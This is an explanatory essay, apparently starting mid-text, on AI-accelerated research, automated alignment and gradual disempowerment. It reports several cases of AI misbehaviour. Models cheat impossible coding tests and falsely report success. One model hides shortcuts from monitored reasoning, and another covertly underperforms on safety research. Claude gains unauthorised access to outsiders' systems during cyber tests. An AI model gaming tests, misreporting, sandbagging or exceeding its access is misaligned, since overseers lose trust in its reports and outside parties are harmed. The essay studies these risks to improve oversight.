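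METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models, also found a speed-up, though a smaller one, after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is less informative about research in which people disagree over what a good result is.

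### What people still review

Anthropic's engineers now spend much of their time directing and reviewing Claude instead of writing code themselves. Infobae reports that by the third quarter of 2026, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If a day's code from one engineer took half an hour to review in 2024, reviewing the larger amount at the same speed would take more than 22 hours. Long stretches of routine code may be quick to read, but at that volume people must skim, check a sample or leave part of the review to software.

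Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. This is the overload Aghion and Tirole described. In response, the company has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it.

Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public website. Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a real improvement, but the other two thirds would have got past both the engineers and Claude. The test also covered only bugs behind incidents that Anthropic already knew about, so it did not measure how the reviewer handles flaws that cause no incident.

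The evidence on the quality of Claude's work has a similar limit. Staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model classified a session as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections, so the rate could rise either because the code improved or because users stopped looking for mistakes. Many employees, though not all, think Claude's code is now about as good as human code.

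People still decide which problems matter. In one test, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers still add a good deal when they know what they are doing, but they can lose track of their own work. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

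Human judgment also supports some of the company's most important safety conclusions. Early in 2026, Anthropic had to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. The company's autonomy tests could no longer settle the question because the model had reached the top of most of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff. They worked with the model and probably knew it well, but 16 colleagues who use the same tools are a small and rather uniform group to base such a conclusion on.

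### Why automated safety research could be convincing and wrong

Faulty code often crashes, but a faulty argument that the next model is safe may go unnoticed until people use the model. The companies hope to have AI produce more of these arguments too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, examines this plan. The institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

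In the plan, one generation of AI agents helps human researchers study how to align the next. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help assess the generation after them. People hand over more of the research with each generation.

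Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the plan could fail because honest agents produce research that passes extensive human checks and is still badly wrong. They set aside the possibilities that the agents sabotage the research, or that nobody finds a way to align the next generation and everyone knows it.

The alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguishes between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear standard of success. A fuzzy task has no such standard, but people may still judge it well. For example, they can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define what a bus looks like. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgment is systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, although no evidence supported it, so asking more of them to review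 a paper on the aether would not have corrected the error.

Safety research has many such tasks because researchers cannot directly measure what they care about. They can check whether a change in training improved a model's coding by rerunning a coding test, but they cannot safely give a very capable model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. Instead they use proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal workings. Someone then has to judge how far these results apply to a different and more capable model.

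If agents learn from reviewers who consistently misjudge this, they learn to make the same mistakes. Training also shifts their errors to where reviewers are least likely to look. Work gets a low score when a reviewer spots an error and a high score when the reviewer misses it, so the agent learns to avoid only the kinds of errors that reviewers catch. The selection argument applies here too, but the approval process also teaches the system which flaws will survive.

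Some errors may be hard to spot because no person would make them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer reading the experimental design might not think to check the file name. Agents also produce more research than people can read carefully, and they may later invent their own measures of alignment. A hidden flaw in one of these measures would affect every project that tried to improve its score on that measure.

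Current models already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These failures are easy to catch because the people who set the tasks know they are impossible. Misleading work is harder to catch when a researcher asks whether a new model is safe, because the researcher doesn't know the answer in advance.

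### Ten papers that share one mistake

An assessment can also go wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new agent is not scheming. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but they may all rely on the same theory of how models behave, in which case they could all be misleading.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that, before anyone studies the new agent, there is a 50% chance that it is scheming and a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong. An honest agent passes every study. A scheming agent has a 50% chance of passing each study if the theory is right, and passes them all if it is wrong. Now suppose the new agent passes every study.

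| Number of studies | Chance of scheming, if the theory is certainly right | Chance of scheming, allowing for the doubt about the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9% |

Doubt about the theory hardly matters when there is only one study, but with ten, a researcher who ignores that doubt underestimates the danger by a factor of about 90. AI agents could quickly produce another ninety studies of the same kind, which would make the evidence look far more impressive but achieve almost nothing. A single study that did not depend on the theory would help much more.

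AI agents may be especially prone to making the same mistakes in their research because they can share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and reward signals. Human scientists in different laboratories at least tend to make different mistakes. Some connections between research results are obvious, such as two papers using the same technique, but researchers may not know about others.

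A main claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely in the models it covers. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the way it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. These four kinds of evidence are better than four studies of one kind. However, if Anthropic's tests cannot detect some form of misalignment, the earlier and current models would both look fine, and two of the four kinds of evidence would fail together. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but a Claude model is not an independent judge of whether Claude models are safe.

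### Why trial and error may come too late

Science has progressed despite much poor judgment. Physicists, for example, gave up the aether after experiments failed to detect it and a better theory made it unnecessary. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects most errors in most fields. Such testing works well in physics but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

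Deployment is the real test of a safety assessment. If the assessment was too optimistic, people find out only after the misaligned model is in use, and if the model is capable enough, its first failure could be catastrophic. When users complained that GPT-4o flattered them, OpenAI could restore an older version because the flattery was visible and the damage was limited. Overseers can't count on either condition if a model is more capable than they are and hides what it is doing.

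This argument applies less strongly to present models. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in present models is often easy to catch, since the models tend to write down what they intend or do something obviously deceptive. Companies can therefore practise on systems whose failures they can survive. What they learn may not carry over to models that surpass human experts, and Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate when it would stop carrying over. They also describe how errors could arise but do not measure how common they are in AI research compared with human research.

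The paper considers two ways of training agents to do this work reliably. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that people can't. But to confirm this, they would need to judge the agents' performance on the tasks people can't check, which is the original problem. The other approach, called scalable oversight, breaks a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has to judge only one disputed step. This helps if each step is easier to judge than the whole. For safety assessments, someone must also combine the answers, and existing methods have no good way of doing this when the probabilities depend on each other.

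Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would show how serious the problem is. In one, a red team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team would try to find them with AI help. The experiment would measure the share of errors caught, which is now mostly a matter of opinion. It would test oversight at AI companies, much as Green wanted government agencies to test their reviewers.

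### Three findings from the autumn of 2026

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it had accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model would have seemed much improved to anyone who judged it by its written reasoning. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The finding shows that a well-meant correction can hide a flaw from the people monitoring for it.

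OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the company did not find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

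The model failed most items under either description, so a researcher looking at one poor result would have had little reason to be suspicious. OpenAI found the pattern by comparing matched tasks, much as researchers found the bias in the hospital score by comparing patients. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Even so, a company that relies on this model for safety research could get worse research than it believes. Bowkis and colleagues assumed that the agents were not holding back, so their paper may be too generous on this point.

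METR reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

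Agreement that risk is low is reassuring only for a time if it rests on a model's inability to do much damage. Each improvement in the model's abilities weakens that argument, while good safeguards could keep working. Abilities are also improving quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

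### When checking is easier than doing

One good reason for optimism is that people can often check work they could not have done. A programmer who would need a week to make a program run faster can time the new version in a minute. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People can confirm that the code runs faster and passes the checks without understanding how the model sped it up.

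In a language such as Lean, a small program checks that every step of a mathematical proof follows from the ones before. A reader then needs to trust only the checking program and the definitions in the theorem, not the person or AI that wrote the proof. In principle, an AI could use such a proof to show that a piece of software never sends a password over the internet unencrypted.

A machine-checked proof removes doubt about whether a system meets its specification, but a reader still has to decide whether the specification states what people want. A flaw in the objective would be in the specification's definitions. For example, a proof that a program never leaks passwords doesn't rule out that it leaks medical records. For a goal such as feeding children well, nobody has a definition to start from.

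An experiment on AI supervision shows both the promise and the limit. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem from safety research, namely how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that they closed:

score = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap runs from how well the weak supervisor does alone to how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers, and the score is the fraction closed. If the two ends were 60% and 80%, a result of 70% would score 0.5. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The AI agents, which designed all their own experiments, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

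This is a remarkable result on a problem that matters for oversight. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and Anthropic reports that the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells. The agents scored extremely well but did less to achieve the purpose behind the score. The researchers learned this by trying the method on larger models, which was safe to do.

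### AI that reviews AI

People can also use AI to check far more than they could read themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for such cases. It first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while collecting material for METR, when they found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2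 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed them all and found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

At one minute per transcript, a person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to read 9.2 million transcripts, so Anthropic could not have gained this knowledge without AI review. The result is still weaker than it sounds, because a reviewer that missed three in ten incidents would find all four known ones about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The company also repeated its search only after an outsider's request had led staff to look at the records again.

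Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team before he joined Anthropic, has argued more broadly that alignment looks solvable. In his view, people only need to build an automated researcher that they can trust and that is about as good as a human one, and it can then work on aligning systems far more capable than people. He thinks models are becoming better aligned, citing evidence that includes automated audits, interpretability research and the experience of the millions of people who use the models every day. Researchers who deliberately tried to create misaligned models have had to push hard to do so, and further training could remove the misbehaviour.

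Leike also expects that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time while AI does more of the work, so they could notice and correct for errors that the agents share. He accepts that AI research involves countless small judgments, but thinks most of them matter little. For an agent with roughly human abilities, companies could also collect good examples from human researchers instead of relying only on their approval.

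This answers part of the institute's argument. Evidence from users does not depend on all the assumptions behind a laboratory test, so it is more useful than another test of the same kind, although it mostly exposes failures that users can recognise. The main disagreement is over whether people will recognise a good safety result. If they will, they can concentrate on the few results that matter, but if their judgment is systematically off, they will approve the wrong results however much time they have. Leike concedes that developers have made little progress in getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues, who thank him for reviewing their paper, say much the same.

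### What outside auditors would need

The companies found most of these problems themselves and published them. Google could have kept quiet about its training error, and OpenAI had little commercial reason to announce that its leading model does worse work on safety. Anthropic notified the organisations whose systems Claude had entered. The companies behaved far better than the Australian officials who suppressed legal advice, and their disclosures are evidence that people in these companies look for flaws that their ordinary figures do not show.

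It is much harder to know what these companies have missed or withheld. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that outside knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. When a company reports no problem, readers cannot tell whether it has none, has not looked, or has decided not to publish.

Outside auditors are meant to help with this. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December. The companies will also form internal safety teams. The agreement is part of a set of voluntary commitments, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

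METR's work at Anthropic suggests asking whether these auditors can run their own tests and publish their findings freely. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on the company's internal version of the Risk Report, so they could check the company's reasoning but could not run a test that the company had never thought of. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

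METR saw much more for its study of research speed. It was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a respectable reason, and for those who think AI is advancing too quickly, the redactions are even a safety measure. But they leave the public in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal.

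Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how well people oversee the company's AI agents. This access could let them design their own tests, such as giving an unreleased model matched tasks with different descriptions, or planting errors in a batch of code and counting how many the reviewers catch. Evaluators who receive only the company's finished report would see results from such tests only if the company had thought to run them.

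## Whether whole societies would notice and correct course

An outside auditor at an AI company knows whose systems to test and roughly what the company wanted from them. Nobody can audit a whole economy or state this way, because nobody ever wrote down what it should achieve. If thousands of institutions hand decisions to AI at about the same time, the combined result may be something no voter would have chosen, even though each institution can still take its own decisions back. Researchers disagree about whether people would notice in time.

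### Why states have needed their citizens

Jan Kulveit was cautiously optimistic in the 2019 discussion of Christiano's essay, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he wrote with Douglas and colleagues, is much more pessimistic. It argues that people influence economies, states and cultures in two ways. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do the work that keeps the systems running, so a state or economy that neglected their basic needs would eventually stop functioning. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

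If AI takes over the work, the second influence disappears and the first gets weaker, since an employer loses nothing when workers it doesn't need go on strike. This could happen even if nobody means harm and no AI seeks power. A firm or ministry replaces people because AI is cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind.

States have relied on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, think this reliance pushed rulers to be more responsive. A country that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights, and AI could remove that reason.

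| | People do most of the work | AI does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of schools | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Extra earnings of educated workers | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| Extra tax, at 30% | $15 billion | $3 billion |
| Effect on the budget | $5 billion gain | $7 billion loss |

Even a finance minister who cares nothing for children will pay for schools while the economy needs educated workers. Once AI does the work instead, the minister will pay only if they value education for its own sake or fear the voters who do.

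"Rentier states" are already in a similar position. They live largely on income such as oil revenue and need their taxpayers less, so they can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and give everyone else less attention. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its people heavily and needs their work.

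Governments also depend on police officers and soldiers to enforce their orders, and these people can refuse to fire on the population they come from. A government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would need far fewer of them, and it might predict protests early enough to prevent them. Officials and judges now apply the law with some discretion. If AI drafts and interprets legislation, the law may become too complicated for people to use without AI's help.

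A state whose citizens had lost their influence over it would be doing well by most ordinary measures. Kulveit and colleagues expect that it might have less crime, less petty corruption, more tax revenue and better public services. These measures would therefore not capture the loss of influence, a flaw affecting the whole country. To measure it, they suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss.

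### How people could keep their rights and lose influence

A government can keep companies in check by regulating those that treat people badly, and public opinion can force it to do so. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also run the other way. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to sway both governments and public attitudes.

Fixing a problem in one system can also weaken another system. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state pays everyone an income from taxes on AI companies. People can then afford to live, but they depend on the state's payments while the state no longer depends on their taxes, which shifts power from the people to the state.

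Owners could lose influence while getting richer. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output. Suppose output grows tenfold while consumer spending only doubles, because companies and their AI systems buy most of what the economy produces. Consumers' share of output would fall from 70% to 14%, and producers would have less reason to care what they want, even though nobody had taken their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical parallel from Millidge, in which England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting in a strong position.

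Voters could have a similar experience. Members of parliament could still reject any law, but they might ask AI what to pass, how to write it and what existing law means. If they also needed AI to check the answers, they would be like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, but without a profit figure that could reveal a mistake.

### The case for expecting people to stay in control

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), offers the main alternative. They think people can and should remain in control of AI, and that this does not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also transformed society. They expect AI's large effects to take decades.

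Their reason is that inventing something is much faster than reorganising work around it. Developers must turn a new capability into a product, people must learn to use it, and organisations must then change their structure, training and rules. Narayanan gives the example of factories adopting electricity in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July conference talk. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. It took 40 years to learn that electricity could power any part of the building, which let them lay out the factory as an assembly line.

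AI does good or harm when people use it, so slow adoption gives employers, courts and regulators many chances to intervene. The pair's 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology uses doctors as an example. In one survey, about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation give the rest good reasons to be careful.

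Narayanan expects knowledge workers to become more like crane operators, who let a machine do the lifting but stay in control. The comparison works best for jobs with visible results. A crane operator can see whether the load has landed in the right place, but a minister who approves an AI-designed benefit rule may not see whom it harms.

He does recognise that people can give control away. In the same talk he warns against treating AI agents as black boxes and against a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they have not mastered and lose what little skill they had. He also thinks an AI that owned and ran a company, hiring and firing people, would be a catastrophe for democracy, however well aligned it was. His view here is close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect competition to push firms in that direction. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription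 as a prediction". If organisations ignore the prescription, people could lose control even if AI spreads as slowly as they expect.

### How these expectations fared in 2026

The wider economy has mostly behaved as they predicted. In May 2026 they discussed an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, found that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

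AI companies have changed much faster. At Anthropic, the share of code written by Claude rose from the low single digits to over 90% in less than two years. Narayanan argues that coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that AI has not reduced the effort of deciding what to build or of understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. But Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change, so Claude now does some of the work of understanding the code too.

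Recent research also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", based on two case studies. But Jaffe and Sherburn reported in *TasteVal* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5, when choosing experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself. They still think that slow steps outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials, would limit the effects of self-improvement.

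Their hopes for ordinary government have been the least fulfilled. They want legislators to use the usual process to fund "resilience", meaning many separate defences such as better-protected hospitals and power grids. They oppose extraordinary measures, which restrict companies before any harm has occurred and bypass normal procedures. In June the US Commerce Department took such a measure, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted two federal interventions to restrict or delay models within about five weeks. Congress had passed none of its three major proposals on frontier AI by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

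Narayanan and Kapoor had warned of this in May, writing that American policymakers were bad at the normal process and would be forced into harsher measures unless they improved. The June order shows that a government can still stop the use of a powerful system within days. But officials were acting on a danger they already had in mind. They would have had no reason to withdraw a model everyone liked that was slowly making benefit decisions less fair.

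### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues without relying on slow adoption. Jedlička points out that feedback in their scenario only ever makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe and hardly anyone fights back. In practice, people who feel threatened by a technology tend to organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters contested the use of AI during their 2023 strike. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did.

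Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow the same path. The EU protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government closely controls its companies, so people in different places may accept AI at different speeds and on different terms. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of very powerful AI change how companies develop it, possibly before such AI exists.

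He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest and regulation but expect both to become less effective. The disagreement is partly about timing. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed scripts. A strike twenty years after the studios stopped hiring writers would achieve nothing. Resistance works best early, while people still have something to withhold, but the harm is also hardest to see then.

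AI and its data centres met plenty of resistance in 2026. On 3 November, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) reports that they sided against data centres in nearly every one. Some opposition was violent. Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a man with attempted murder after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An Indianapolis legislator said someone had shot at his home and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

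Jedlička was right that people would not just watch, but it is less clear that they would resist a flaw nobody measures. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) lists the opponents' complaints as utility bills, water use and air pollution. Households can see their electricity bills and the building site, but they get no comparable notice if an AI system in that building leads a welfare office to treat some families unfairly. Keeping the data centre out of town wouldn't correct the system, because the company can run it somewhere else.

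The votes could still help indirectly by slowing institutions' adoption of new systems. In the earlier calculation, the institution ended up with 1,800 measured and 5,000 unmeasured flaws. If public opposition halved the rate of adoption, and with it the rate at which flaws arrived, those numbers would be 900 and 2,500. People would live with half as many flaws, even though they hadn't identified any of them. About three quarters of the remaining flaws would still be unmeasured.

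A petition by AI workers is better evidence that people can resist a danger they have not yet felt. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington in July to create international tools for deliberately slowing development if AI begins to advance beyond human control. Electricity bills had not prompted them, but they worked with the systems every day and knew far more about them than most voters do. They were also worried about AI in general, whereas an institution can correct a flawed objective only if someone is worried about the particular system that has it.

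Visible problems may even draw attention away from hidden ones. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments under constant pressure from public outrage move their best analysts to the latest crisis until nobody is left to study slow problems. In Sahoo's simulation, people lose the capacity to recover control after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These figures deserve little weight because they come from a model's assumptions, not observed governments. The mechanism is plausible, though, and Jedlička accepts part of it. He notes that societies recognised some harms only once the technology was deeply entrenched, as with fossil fuels and climate change. He also warns against survivorship bias, since past recoveries don't guarantee another.

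### The argument over handing decisions to AI

The heads of AI companies have argued in public about how much people should delegate to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

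Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction makes sense for a car, whose passenger chooses the destination, notices if the car goes somewhere else, and can read public crash statistics. It is harder to apply inside an institution, where governing consists largely of tasks such as drafting tenders, scoring bids and summarising reports for ministers. The school district's purchasing system performs only such tasks, yet it effectively decides what children get for lunch. Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI accumulating tasks like these without anyone ever voting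 to let it govern.

It would be more useful to separate tasks by whether people can judge the results for themselves. By that test, driving would mostly count as safe, and designing a benefit policy would not. The executives' quarrel doesn't settle where other tasks belong, because everyone who spoke publicly wanted humans to keep formal authority but said much less about how those humans would know what they were approving.

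### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how fast AI will spread. The announcement that ended Robodebt came about five years after the first legal warnings. If AI takes 40 years to spread through government, as electricity did in factories, officials could make eight corrections of that length in a row and apply the lessons of each to the next system. If it takes five years, most agencies will have installed their systems before anyone has corrected the first.

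The two sides also measure adoption differently. Narayanan and Kapoor object to counting how many people have access to AI, and prefer to measure how much people use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. But hours of use can also mislead, because a ministry might use AI for only 2% of its working time and still take every new benefit rule from it. Finding out who has real authority would require counting the important decisions that people approve without checking.

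They also disagree about how hard it would be to switch a system off. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, and customers could use a rival's models in the meantime. Switching off AI would be much harder for a country whose hospitals, ports and tax offices all depended on it and whose staff who once did the work had left. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore distinguish delegation from disempowerment. People who delegate may keep effective decision rights, other ways to do the job, and institutions able to change the arrangement. They become permanently disempowered only if no realistic way back remains.

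Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate how slowly institutions adopt new technology with American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising. Their example is also worrying, because the same inertia that delays the adoption of AI could later make institutions slow to remove a flawed system.

Finally, the two sides expect people to have different sources of information. Kulveit and colleagues foresee a public that gets its news and analysis from AI, and officials who need one AI system to review another. Narayanan hopes more people will have the job of evaluating AI and working out for themselves why its solutions succeed. So far, people outside the systems have often supplied the decisive evidence. Australians, for example, could disprove false debts with payslips from their employers. If a single AI system paid the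 benefits, answered the complaints and compiled the error statistics, officials could be left with no independent records to check it against.

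## What the cases share, and how to estimate flaws nobody has found

The real cases so far differ in who exposed the flaw and in how long correction took. The table compares six of them and leaves out the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where the fault was a malfunction. It shows the time before and after exposure separately, because missing numbers mostly delay exposure, while bad incentives mostly delay the correction that follows.

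| Flaw | Did the institution measure the harm? | Who exposed it | Time in use before exposure | Time from exposure to correction | Who began the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital score predicted cost instead of need | No, though it had the data | Academic researchers | At least 6 years | Unknown for the product on sale | The developer, after the researchers contacted it |
| Robodebt averaged a year's pay | Once, in 2014 | Recipients, charities and newspapers | About 18 months | 35 months | The government, forced by court cases |
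| Dutch tax authority treated mistakes as fraud and used nationality in choosing whom to check | No, though it had the data | A childcare centre, a childminding agency and journalists | About 7 years | Unclear (the government resigned after 20 months) | The government, forced by journalists and parliament |
| Face analysis often failed on darker-skinned women | Unknown | Academic researchers | Unknown | 66 days to just over 6 months | Three companies, after researchers named them |
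| GPT-4o flattered its users | Not before release | Users | About 3 days | About 2 days | OpenAI, amid public complaints |
| GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research | Not routinely | OpenAI staff | Unknown | Cause still unknown in November 2026 | OpenAI |

In every case, somebody had the legal power from the start to stop the system, so a lack of authority caused none of the delays. People found the flaws by comparing the system's results with something else, such as patients' health, a list of parents, a rival chatbot or the same task under a different description. Except with GPT-4o, where OpenAI's usage data helped, nobody first noticed the flaw from a figure that the institution routinely tracked.

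There are exceptions in both directions. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6 Astra without outside pressure, while the officials behind Robodebt continued the scheme after measuring its error rate. Once a flaw was exposed, institutions corrected it fastest where the people in charge lost little by doing so, and slowest where they had to give up promised savings.

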